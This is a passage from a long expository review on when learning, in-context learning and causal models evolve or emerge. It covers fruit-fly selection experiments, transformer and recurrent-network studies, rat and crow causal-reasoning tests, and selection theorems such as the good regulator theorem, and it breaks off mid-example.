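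### Flies, fruit juice and quinine

Comparing living species is a poor way to test this, as the lizard study illustrated. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that such comparisons rest on assumptions about the evolutionary past that researchers often cannot check. They add that theorists mean quite different things by "change". Experiments with fruit flies avoid both problems. A new generation takes about two weeks, so researchers can choose the pattern of change themselves and see what evolves.

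In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept fly populations for 51 generations in conditions they expected to favour learning. Females chose where to lay their eggs, and the researchers paired one option with a bitter substance. The ancestral flies had shown no detectable response to this training. Their descendants learned faster and remembered longer.

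A year later the two researchers found that larvae from the populations that had evolved better learning competed less well than larvae from control populations. Crossing the populations with one another did not remove the handicap, so inbreeding was not the cause. The larvae had this handicap whether or not they ever used their ability to learn, like the half point in the insect example. In *Learning Ability and Longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found that selection for better learning shortened the flies' lives. They also found that flies from populations selected for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, although this difference disappeared with age. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such trade-offs could be one reason fruit flies do not learn better than they do.

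The result that is hardest to reconcile with the two-by-two table comes from a later experiment. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested whether learning would evolve even if the same choice was best in every generation. They gave flies an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly to lay eggs on, over three periods of three hours. Under one regime, the pineapple jelly contained quinine, which tastes bitter to the adults and kills the larvae, during the first period. Neither jelly contained quinine in the other two periods, and the researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid on the orange jelly in the last period. A fly that remembered the bitter pineapple therefore had more descendants. A comparison regime was the same but without quinine, so only an inherited preference for orange could help. Two more regimes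 rewarded pineapple in the same way.

Each regime started with eight separate populations and ran for 47 generations, with some interruptions. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 wiped out 14 of the 39 populations in the experiment. The populations that had the opportunity to learn still evolved better learning, even though orange (or pineapple) had been the right choice in every generation.

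According to the table, a fixed response wins in such a world, but the table's scores are for a fixed response that is already perfect, and a real population has to evolve one. Suppose that the insects in a world of nutritious red plants start with a weak inherited preference and choose red 60% of the time. They average 6 points, while a learner gets 9. Learning loses its advantage only as the inherited preference approaches its best value, as a model by Daniel Papaj had predicted. Mery and Kawecki set out to test this prediction. So "stable conditions favour a fixed response" describes the expected end point of evolution, and selection may favour learning for many generations before a population reaches it.

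The opportunity to learn also changed how the inborn preference evolved. Flies that could learn evolved a stronger inborn preference for pineapple than flies that could not, but a weaker one for orange. Theorists had predicted both effects. Learning can slow genetic change, because a fly with the wrong inborn preference can still lay its eggs in the right place and pass that preference on. Learning can also speed up genetic change, which biologists call the Baldwin effect, by letting a population survive with behaviour that its genes do not yet produce unaided.

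### How fixed, how reliable

*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) splits "change" into two quantities that experimenters can vary separately in flies: how fixed the best choice is, and how reliably experience indicates it. If one option is best in a share f of generations, an inherited preference for it is right with probability f. If experience points to the best option with probability r, a learned choice is right with probability r. Learning is worthwhile if r exceeds f by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of learning. A world can be highly changeable and still not favour learning, because experience may be no better a guide than an inherited preference.

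A later experiment by the same two researchers tested whether selection could change which associations flies learn easily. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know at birth, describes how they paired an unpleasant taste with colour or odour for dozens of generations. Where odour was the reliable warning and colour was not, the flies evolved to learn better about odour and worse about colour. Further work on these flies is impossible because, according to the laboratory's website, Cognition on the Wing, the laboratory lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown.

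Flies also use such learning outside small laboratory boxes. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, flies in a greenhouse were more attracted to an odour they had previously encountered with palatable food. The effect was small, but similar in size to the one in Mery and Kawecki's laboratory tests.

Selection for learning can also fail. Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, trained flies to associate one of two odours with sugar and bred only those that chose the correct arm of a maze twice, the second time four hours after training. Across the selected populations, about 52% of the flies that entered an arm chose correctly in the learning test at both generation 4 and generation 10. In the stock the flies came from, genetic differences accounted for only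 about 7% of the variation in learning scores, compared with 61% for willingness to climb into the maze. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports that ten generations of a similar procedure improved learning in all four selected populations of a parasitic wasp. Learning would have helped the flies as much as the wasps, but the flies seem to have lacked the inherited differences in learning that selection requires. Selection instead changed their willingness to climb, which also affected which flies passed the test.

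### Two ways for a transformer to know something

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence, called the prompt, and can compare each item with the ones before it. It can get an answer from two places.

A transformer can use information from two places. One is its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the network. Storing knowledge there is called in-weights learning. For example, a language model can translate "dog" into French because the word appeared many times in its training data. The other place is the prompt. If someone gives the model a short glossary of an invented language, it can translate the words in the glossary even though they never appeared in training. This is called in-context learning, and it changes no parameters. The information exists only in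 the network's temporary activity and disappears with the prompt. Training must produce the ability to learn in context, just as evolution had to produce the fly's ability to learn.

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares in-weights learning with genetic evolution, and in-context learning with plasticity, the ability of one set of genes to produce different bodies or behaviour in different conditions. Its example of plasticity is a water flea that grows a protective helmet and a tail spine when it detects chemicals from predators. If the comparison holds, a transformer should learn to rely on its weights when its training environment is stable, and on context when the environment changes and prompts are reliable.

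They tested this with two tasks. One used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character had a label, 0 or 1, and the network had to give the label of a query character. The prompt contained two labelled characters, one of which always matched the query, so the network could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. They varied the probability that labels in the prompt were correct, from 50% to 100%. They also varied the stability of the labels, α, from 0 to 1. At 0, every character gets a new random label at each training step, and at 1, labels never change.

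In the other task, the network was given ten points on a sine wave and had to predict another. The researchers varied the noise in the points and how quickly the wave changed from step to step. They trained 819 small transformers for 50,000 steps each.

To find out which source a network relied on, they gave it prompts that contradicted its training environment and measured how far its answer was from what the prompt implied (E_context) and from what the training environment implied (E_weights). The score is

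S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights).

The score is close to 1 for a network that follows the prompt and close to 0 for one that follows its weights. A network that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so the score cannot show when neither the prompt nor the weights are useful.

The main results matched the prediction. In the sine task, reliance on the prompt fell steeply as stability rose. In the Omniglot task, reliance also collapsed as α approached 1. Below about 0.95, however, the reliability of the labels in the prompt mattered most.

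That threshold depends heavily on the size of the task. At an α of 0.95, a character's label flips about once every 40 training steps. Each step contains 128 prompts, so if the queries fall evenly across 1,623 characters, a given character appears as the query about three times before its label flips. A network that adjusts its weights in small increments has little chance of memorising a label in three exposures. Stability is therefore relative to how fast the learner absorbs information, as it is for animals.

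The sine task has a problem of its own. As Ku and colleagues give the rule, the parameters of each new wave are a weighted average of the last wave's and a random draw:

θ(new) = α·θ(old) + (1 − α)·θ(random).

Averaging of this kind slows the waves' rate of change and also makes them more alike. Once the process has settled, the variance of the parameters is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of the random draws, or one ninth when α is 0.8. A single memorised wave then fits most of the waves the network is given fairly well. Some of the preference for weights in "stable" environments must therefore come from lack of variety. The Omniglot task doesn't have this problem, since about half the characters have each label whatever the value of α.

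### Which strategy comes first

The transformers differed most clearly from biology when the labels in the Omniglot prompts were always correct. They kept relying on the prompt even if no label ever changed, whereas evolutionary theory predicts that a stable environment will eliminate plasticity, because maintaining it uses up resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may take almost no resources to maintain in a transformer, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard to be worthwhile. Training would also tend to preserve in-context learning, because it changes weights in response to errors, and a network that copies a label that is always correct makes hardly any.

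When the labels in the prompt were sometimes wrong and the characters' true labels never changed, the networks relied on the prompt early in training and gradually shifted to relying on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this with genetic assimilation, which the biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated in fruit flies. He exposed pupae to heat, which made some develop wings without the usual cross-veins, and bred only from those. Eventually the flies developed such wings without any heat. Mery and Kawecki's experiment is at least as close a comparison, because learning was also useful there before the inherited preference had adapted.

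In the sine task with an α of 0.8, however, networks relied on their weights first and used the prompt later. Ku and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each strategy is to learn. In the Omniglot task, copying a label requires a simple comparison, while memorising the labels means seeing each character many times. In the sine task, memorising one average wave is easy, while fitting a new wave to ten points requires the network to develop something like a statistical procedure. They measured the difficulty of each strategy by adding up a network's errors over all of training in an environment that strongly favoured that strategy. In both tasks, the strategy with the lower total appeared first.

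They also tested the explanation directly by cutting the number of characters to 100, which makes memorising much easier. As predicted, the networks then relied on their weights first, not the prompt. This is good evidence about where networks start, but it doesn't explain why they eventually switched to the prompt, whose labels were right 95% of the time. In this version each label lasted about 2,000 training steps on average, and each character was the query more than once per step. Weights that kept up with the changes would have been right far more often than the prompt, so the networks seem to have switched from a better strategy to a worse one. The training schedule, which has no counterpart in evolution, may be the cause. It shrinks the adjustments to the weights as training goes on, and a network whose weights can no longer keep up does better to use the prompt.

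### Learning not to learn

Ku and colleagues' transformers were given their examples, but an animal usually has to spend time or risk a bad meal to gain experience. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) models this with a simple gambling task. An agent lives for T turns and pulls one of two levers on each. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0. The risky lever's average reward is fixed within each life but varies between lives, following a bell curve centred at −1 with a standard deviation of σ_p, so the risky lever is worse on average. Individual pulls vary around the lever's average with a standard deviation of σ_l.

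Here σ_p measures how much lives differ, and σ_l measures how hard it is to learn from experience. The best plan is to try the risky lever n times, estimate its average, and then stick with whichever lever looks better. Its expected total can be put in the form

−n + (T − n)·[s·φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s)], where s = σ_p² / √(σ_p² + σ_l²/n).

The term −n is the average loss from the trial pulls. The square bracket is the expected gain on each remaining turn, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ, as before, is the share of the curve below that point. s measures how far n trials typically move the agent's estimate. An agent that never tries the risky lever gets 0, so learning is worthwhile only if some n makes the total positive. The table shows the formula's results for four invented settings.

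| σ_p | σ_l | Turns in a life | Lives in which the risky lever is better | Best number of trial pulls | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 31% | 2 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 31% | about 87 | 81 |

With a σ_p of 0.5, lives are so alike that the inherited choice is nearly always right. With a σ_p of 2 and a σ_l of 20, an agent would gain a great deal from knowing the risky lever's average, but it can't learn this in 100 turns without losing more than it gains, so it should behave as if there were nothing to learn. With 1,000 turns, it should spend nearly 90 of them learning the average. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that fixed behaviour suits both what never changes and what is too complex to learn in the time available.

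They then trained recurrent neural networks, which have a memory, on many such lives. Training changed the weights only between lives, so during a life a network could adapt only through its internal activity. Some networks came to explore and then choose, while others always pulled the safe lever. The boundary between the two behaviours was sharp and shifted with the length of life as the mathematics predicted.

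Near the boundary, whether a network learned to explore depended on its random starting point. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting points, in a setting where learning was the slightly better strategy. One group learned to explore, and another never pulled the risky lever. A network that has settled on the safe lever is stuck there, because small changes only lower its score.

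The pattern also appeared in a maze of 6 by 6 squares with a small reward in a fixed place, a medium reward in one of 5 possible places and a large reward in one of 11. Networks trained on short lives walked straight to the small reward every time. Networks trained on longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained on still longer lives searched for the large one. A network trained for one length of life performed worse at other lengths, and its performance fell further as the difference grew.

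Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, replaced training with simulated natural selection. Each of 1,000 individuals inherited a network of ten units that predicted the quality of food from a cue. An individual could spend part of its life improving these predictions and the rest eating. Learning was less likely to evolve when conditions were nearly constant or lives were short, which agrees with Stephens and with Lange and Sprekeler. Once learning had evolved, the length of the learning period depended clearly on lifespan but hardly on how often or how much the environment changed. Kozielska and Weissing supplied the learning rule, and selection could only adjust how long and how strongly individuals used it, whereas Lange and Sprekeler's networks had to acquire a way of learning during training.

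### How closely the cases correspond

The quantities in Stephens's argument have counterparts in each experiment, some closer than others.

| | Mery and Kawecki's flies (2004) | Ku and colleagues' transformers | Lange and Sprekeler's networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between lifetimes | None: the same jelly always pays | Labels or waves change between training steps | The risky lever's average differs between lives |
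| Reliability of experience | Quinine marks the wrong jelly in every generation | Share of correct labels, or noise in the points | Noise in each payoff |
| Length of experience | Three hours with quinine | 2 or 10 examples | Up to the whole life |
| Cost of learning | Weaker larvae, shorter lives | None during use | Poor payoffs while exploring |

The row on cost shows the largest mismatch. The ability to learn is a burden to flies even if they never use it, while Lange and Sprekeler's networks are at a disadvantage only when they explore, and the transformers' only burden is the training needed to acquire a strategy. The biological prediction clearly failed only in the transformers that had perfect prompts, and that failure involves this difference.

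The network experiments also leave out conditions that change during a lifetime. The labels, waves and levers stay the same until the prompt or the life ends, and the experiments represent unpredictability as noise. An agent benefits from averaging all its experience when the world is noisy but steady, but if the world changes, it does better by forgetting old experience. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that the rate of change would play a similar role to lifespan, but they didn't test this.

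The designers also set up the network tasks so that learning was possible. One of the two characters in every Omniglot prompt matched the query, so the network could copy its label whenever the labels were reliable. At every turn, the lever networks received as inputs their last payoff and how much of their life had passed. The flies in the maze experiment had no such guarantee that learning was possible, and selection did not improve their learning. The network experiments are therefore good evidence about which of two available strategies training will favour, but much weaker evidence that training will produce an ability to learn when nobody has designed the task to allow it.

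Some of the agreement between flies and networks was to be expected. Stephens's argument is about which strategy does best, and any process that reliably improves a score should end up near that strategy, whether it works on genes or on weights. The orders in which strategies appeared are more informative, because knowing how well each strategy does is not enough to predict them. The transformers began with whichever strategy was easier to acquire, even when the other was better in the long run, and some of the lever networks never left the strategy they had settled on.

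## Tests of causal understanding in rats, crows and people

The fruit flies that Mery and Kawecki bred learned which jelly was bitter without needing to know why. Associating a flavour with a bad taste was enough to keep them from laying eggs in the jelly with quinine. According to the evolutionary argument, selection also favours causal models, which give the right predictions when something is changed from outside. But associations, trial and error and inherited habits are simpler and can often produce the same behaviour. To show that an animal has a causal model, a researcher therefore has to find a situation in which these simpler mechanisms would lead to different behaviour than a causal model would.

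### Seeing a wet window and making one

Pearl's distinction between observation and intervention provides such a situation. *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?* (Dwyer and Burgess, 2011) illustrates it with rain, which wets both a window and the washing on the line. Someone indoors who sees a wet window can infer that the washing is wet too. She can't infer this if she has just turned on a sprinkler that reaches the window but not the washing. Someone who had learned only to associate wet windows with wet washing would expect wet washing in both cases.

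An animal might expect food less after producing an event itself just because acting takes time and attention, so a lower expectation alone does not show a causal model. The test also needs a comparison in which producing the event should make no difference. For example, if a tone causes a light and the light causes food, an animal that produces the tone has as much reason to expect food as one that only hears it. An animal with a causal model should therefore expect food less after producing an event only when the event and the food are separate effects of a common cause.

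### Rats that make their own tone

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006), Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues made this comparison and concluded that rats make causal inferences that the associative theories of the time could not explain. The procedural details come from Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann's *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006).

In the first experiment, hungry rats were trained for six days on three kinds of trial, each given four times a day. In one, a light came on for ten seconds and was followed by a tone. In another, the same light was followed by sugar solution. In the third, a burst of noise and the sugar solution came together. For some rats, a clicking sound replaced the light, and the tone and the noise swapped roles. A rat that assumes earlier events cause later ones would learn that the light causes both the tone and the sugar.

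The researchers then put a lever in each chamber for the first time. Some rats heard the tone whenever they pressed their lever. Each had a partner in the next chamber that heard the tone at the same moments, whatever the partner did with its own lever. Other pairs heard the noise in the same way. Over two days, each rat produced one sound and was the partner for the other. The researchers counted how often the rats poked their noses into the feeder during the sound, as a sign that they expected sugar.

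Rats that produced the tone poked less than rats that only heard it, but the researchers found no such difference for the noise. A causal model predicts this, because a rat that has made the tone itself has no reason to infer the light, and so no reason to expect the sugar. But the evidence was not strong. The researchers excluded five of the 32 rats for poking too little in training and lost the data from four more when equipment failed. The crucial test, of whether the drop was larger for the tone than for the noise, only just reached the usual 5% threshold.

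A further experiment compared the common cause with a chain. Half of the 40 rats learned that the tone followed the light (common cause), and half learned that the light followed the tone (chain). All then learned that sugar followed the light. During the tone, rats that had produced it poked less, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on the training. The predicted pattern, a drop only after common-cause training, appeared between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended.

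That is the right time to test the rats trained on the chain, since for them the sugar was due after ten seconds of tone and ten of light. But for the rats trained on the common cause, the tone and the sugar had both come straight after the light, so the sugar was due during the tone. The difference between producing and hearing the tone therefore matched the theory only when these rats had little reason to expect sugar. The rats trained on the chain also poked less than the others when they merely heard the tone, so their poking had less room to drop.

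### Is the rat just busy?

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a simpler explanation. A rat pressing a lever does not have its nose in the feeder, so it will visit the feeder less during a sound it produces by pressing, whatever it expects.

Blaisdell and colleagues had already considered and rejected the explanation that pressing the lever kept rats from visiting the feeder. In their first experiment, rats that produced the tone and rats that only heard it pressed the lever about equally often, 21 and 19 times on average. Rats that produced the noise also poked into the feeder at a high rate. Dwyer and Burgess reply that the relevant measure is lever pressing during the sounds, which the original study did not record for all conditions. When Dwyer and colleagues repeated the two experiments and recorded this, they found that feeder visits were low where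 lever pressing was high.

They also failed to reproduce the pattern that the causal interpretation depends on, because in their rats, producing the sound reduced feeder visits after the control training as well. Dwyer and Burgess acknowledge that a later study by members of the original team counts against their view, and that no experiment had directly tested whether competition between the two responses explains the original pattern. They also accept that such competition does not prove that rats cannot reason about causes. A person can't switch on a sprinkler at the front of the house and take in the washing at the back at the same time, however well she understands both. Dwyer and Burgess rest their case on Morgan's Canon, a rule stated by the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan in 1894, that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do.

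Later experiments were harder to reconcile with the causal account. In *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012), pressing a new lever reduced the response to the tone equally after common-cause and chain training. In a second experiment, the researchers taught other rats beforehand that the lever could cause the tone. This should have given a rat with a causal model more reason to discount the light, but pressing the lever no longer affected the response. In a third experiment, rats with common-cause training responded more to the tone when it followed a signal they had learned to associate with it. A causal model predicts a weaker response, because the signal provided another explanation for the tone.

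Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, found fault with both explanations. They gave 20 rats the common-cause training, then recorded every tenth of a second whether each rat was touching the lever, in the feeder or at the far side of the chamber. As in earlier studies, rats that had produced the tone spent less time in the feeder while it played. But in the ten seconds before the tone, the same rats had spent more time there than their partners, and this difference was nearly as large (12.4 on the researchers' scale, compared with 13.1 for the drop during the tone). Neither explanation predicts a difference before the rat has touched the lever.

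Bowers and Timberlake explain both differences by how rats feed. A hungry rat investigates places where it has found food, then grabs and bites small objects that stick out, such as the lever, much as it would seize a cricket. A rat that produces the tone always hears it at the moment of grabbing, while its partner may hear it at any point. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the partners, whose levers did nothing. Their feeder visits also rose before they touched the lever, fell below the usual level around the time of contact and then rose again. Since their levers produced no tone, the dip doesn't require a rat to think about what caused one.

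The same recordings are evidence against simple competition between lever contact and feeder visits. Over intervals of a few seconds, the two had an average correlation of only −0.03. Bowers and Timberlake estimate that competition could explain the whole drop only if the correlation were more negative than −0.8.

They also question whether the causal model predicts the original result. The rats had not seen the light come on before the tone, so if they believed that the light caused the sugar, they should have expected no sugar, whether they produced the tone or only heard it. In their chain experiments, Blaisdell and colleagues removed the bulb before testing, which might have left a rat unsure about the light. But a rat that has seen that the light is off and still goes to the feeder because of a tone is behaving as an associative learner would.

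Bowers and Timberlake did not include the noise or the chain, so their feeding sequence explains why a rat visits the feeder less after pressing the lever, but not why the original study found this for the tone and not for the noise. They do not conclude that rats lack causal reasoning, and other experiments provide evidence for it. In *Reasoning rats*, Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006) studied blocking, in which an animal that already knows one signal for an outcome learns little about a second signal presented with the first. Blocking makes sense for a causal reasoner only if two causes together would produce more of the outcome than one does, and the outcome was not already at its maximum. They report that blocking in rats is sensitive to both conditions, which a fixed rule for strengthening associations would not predict. The lever experiments, however, provide little support for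 a causal model, because the drop in feeder visits has other explanations and the pattern that would exclude them has not appeared reliably.

### Crows that learn and crows that watch

New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, so they seem more promising candidates. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) gave crows a tube of water with food floating out of reach, which the crows could raise by dropping in stones. They did not do this spontaneously, but they quickly learned to do it and to choose objects that worked. Some discarded useless objects before seeing their effect on the water. When the link between object and reward was arbitrary, the crows did not learn to tell rewarded objects from unrewarded ones. The researchers concluded that association alone could not explain the crows' performance.

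An inherited bias might explain it, though. Dunlap and Stephens made odour the reliable warning for dozens of generations of flies, and the flies evolved to learn more readily about odour than colour. Crows' ancestors got food by moving one object with another, and selection may have made crows quick to learn about objects that move things. Crows with this bias would learn the causal link more easily than the arbitrary one, even without a model of either.

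A stricter test rules out trial and error. In *Of babies and birds*, Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) let crows and two-year-old children observe that one event went with another, then gave them the chance to produce the effect with an action they had not yet tried. The children did so, but the crows did not. Someone who watches the wind shake a branch and then shakes it themselves takes the same step. The researchers concluded that complex tool use is not sufficient for this ability to evolve. Jacobs and colleagues replied in 2015 that crows and their relatives can create such interventions, and Taylor's group answered that the evidence was not conclusive.

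When a crow fails a test that a child passes, the result is also difficult to interpret, because the two have different bodies, motives and experience. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans*, a separate study of tool choice, does not compare the species directly because their training, rewards and apparatus differed. Any of these differences could explain a failure, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success.

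### What flexible behaviour can show

Crows have solved problems that seem to require foresight. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, researchers gave eight crows pieces that were too short to reach food. Four joined pieces into working tools, and one made tools of three and four pieces when it needed them. The researchers argue that direct reinforcement cannot explain this, but say that the underlying processes "remain opaque for now". In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, three of four crows chose different objects depending on the apparatus they had watched someone set up for later. Nine crows began that study, but five did not pass the initial training.

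Part of this skill is inherited. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* includes an experiment in which all the young crows made and used tools, even those that had never met an adult of their species or seen a person demonstrate. Other parts seem to require learning. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that captive adults that are skilled with sticks do not cut the more elaborate tools that some wild crows make from pandanus leaves, even when given the leaves. An inherited tendency to handle sticks, combined with ordinary learning, may therefore explain much of a crow's success. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) likewise warn that several mechanisms can lead a crow to use one tool to obtain another.

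Researchers often treat flexible behaviour as the best evidence for planning and other complex abilities, but according to Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, nobody had systematically defended the link. Since simpler mechanisms can often explain the same behaviour, a sceptic can always appeal to a rule like Morgan's Canon, which favours the simpler explanation by default.

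The three philosophers and biologists reject a blanket preference for simpler explanations and propose that evolutionary evidence should help to decide between explanations. If several unrelated lineages have the same ability and live in the same kind of environment, that is some reason to expect the ability in another lineage living in that kind of environment. Flexible behaviour could then count in favour of complex cognition even if no experiment could rule out every alternative.

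It may be reasonable to consider where and how crows live when interpreting their behaviour. But a researcher who credits crows with a causal model partly for that reason can't then use them as evidence that such conditions produce causal models, because the argument would be circular. To infer that selection produces causal models, researchers need some lineages in which other evidence has established the ability, and the rat experiments show how hard that evidence is to get.

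Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, also object to the starting point. They argue that complex behaviour need not come from a complex mechanism, and that researchers look for abilities such as causal inference in other species because humans have them. In their view, cognition evolved as part of each animal's way of sensing and moving, so animals with very different bodies are unlikely to have evolved the same general ability. If they are right, it may be less useful to ask whether a crow has a causal model than to ask how its eyes, beak and habits work together to get the food out.

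### A faster wheel and no better understanding

People can form causal models, but they can also improve a technology without improving their understanding of it. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, asked people to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Participants worked in chains, and each made several attempts before passing their last settings and the resulting speeds to the next person. The wheels became faster along the chains. The researchers also tested understanding by asking participants to predict which of two wheels would be faster, and later participants did no better than earlier ones.

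In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This did not improve understanding overall. People who received a theory that covered only one of the physical principles tended to focus on that principle and pay less attention to the rest.

This kind of chain resembles natural selection, because people try variations and the next person starts from settings that did well. Nobody has to know why the new settings are better, so the wheel can improve without anyone's causal model improving to match.

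The participants may all have had a partial grasp of wheels and weights from the start, even though their understanding didn't grow. They also chose which settings to try, whereas mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs. The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud have argued that practical reasoning about tools and objects is central to how people improve technology, and a test of predictions about pairs of wheels could miss some of that skill. The task also made copying easy, because each attempt took little effort and came with a measured speed, whereas a bridge designer can't build several bridges to see which one stands.

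### From useful to evolved

A causal model would be useful to a rat, a crow or a person moving weights on a wheel. But selection favours it only if it improves on what the animal already does, and an animal that can learn by trial and error already does quite well.

Suppose an animal faces 1,000 feeding problems in its life and needs ten attempts to learn the solution to any one of them. If the problem is the same every time, trial and error wastes ten attempts, or 1% of the total. A causal model that gave the solution at once could save only those ten attempts, and the tissue supporting it might well use more energy than the extra food provides. If the animal instead faces 100 different problems ten times each, it uses all its attempts on learning, because each problem disappears just as the animal has learned to solve it. A causal model would then be very useful. For a causal model to have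 this advantage, the problems must not only change but also be new to the animal and its ancestors, while sharing some causal structure that it can recognise.

The experiments with rats and crows don't show whether the animals' ancestors faced problems of this kind. The rats also have little to lose. A rat that treats a tone it produced itself as a sign of sugar makes an unnecessary visit to a feeder a few centimetres away. An experiment in which the mistake lost the rat much of its food for the day, and in which it had no chance to learn from the mistake, would be closer to the conditions in which selection could favour distinguishing signals an animal produced from those it didn't.

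## Proofs that robust agents must have learned a causal model

Researchers who experiment on rats and crows have to infer from a few choices that the animal has a causal model, and each choice usually has a simpler explanation. Some theorists instead try to prove that any agent, whether a crow, a person or a neural network, must have a causal model if it performs well enough in a wide enough range of conditions.

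### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these proofs comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anyone who wants to control a complex system has to model it. They also concluded that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

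In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in one of several states, a regulator acts, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. The best regulators make outcomes vary least, as measured by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state. If the two actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action with the more common outcome, so it is not one of the best regulators. If both actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator loses nothing by always taking the same one. That leaves one action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model of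 the system.

But a regulator that does the same thing in every state also has one action for each state. Imagine a gardener who never waters her plants, in a climate where unwatered plants always die. The outcome is the same every year, so its entropy is zero. By the theorem's definitions, she is a good regulator and her inaction is a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby note that some equally successful regulators are not models even in this sense, although those are unnecessarily complex.

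In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) writes that the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. He also objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that just copies its input would count as a model.

His repair changes the problem so that the regulator first receives some information about the system and decides what to keep. Later it receives more information, which determines its task, and only then does it act. The regulator is like a scout who surveys a valley in the morning and brings back a note. In the evening, her commander asks about the river crossing, the enemy's camp or the state of the road. The note can leave out everything but the crossing if that is all he ever asks about, but if he might ask about anything, it has to include everything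 she learned that could affect an answer.

Wentworth proves that the information the regulator keeps must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given its observations. The proof requires that the regulator decides optimally, that it keeps as little information as possible, and that the later tasks are varied enough. The tasks are varied enough if, whenever two observations imply different probabilities, at least one possible task has a different best action for each observation. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, builds on one of his intermediate versions and allows for outcomes that are partly random.

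The term "selection theorem" comes from a research programme that Wentworth proposed later in 2021. His corrected version of the good regulator theorem does not cover cause and effect, because the probabilities of the system's states do not determine what would happen if someone intervened.

### Good choices after the world has changed

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a selection theorem about causal models. In their decision task, an agent makes one choice, perhaps after observing some facts about its environment, which consists of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent's payoff depends on its choice and on variables in the environment that the choice must not affect. Diagnosing a patient fits this description, but steering a robot does not, because the robot's movements change what it faces next.

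The environment then shifts. An outside intervention fixes a variable at one value, or changes it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as swapping "on" and "off". The shift can also be a random choice among several such changes, with known odds. The agent knows what the shift is but gets no practice in the new conditions.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's regret, measured in average payoff, is at most δ for any shift of these kinds or any lottery between them. They also exclude tasks in which one policy is best in every environment, since an agent could do well at those without learning anything.

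If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. If δ is small, the choices determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. The result holds for almost all tasks. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never its average.

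Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out a policy with low regret.

### Ants and aphids

An invented example with two variables shows how the proof works. Each morning, a biologist decides whether to travel to a distant plant to collect aphids, without knowing whether it has aphids or ants that day. Staying at home is worth 0. If there are no ants, the trip is worth 6 when the plant has aphids and −4 when it doesn't. Ants bite, so their presence lowers these values to 4 and −6.

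The plant has ants on half of all days. It has aphids on 80% of the days with ants and on 20% of the days without. Two causal explanations fit these figures equally well. The ants may carry the aphids to the plant, or the aphids' sugary droppings may attract the ants. Suppose the ants carry the aphids.

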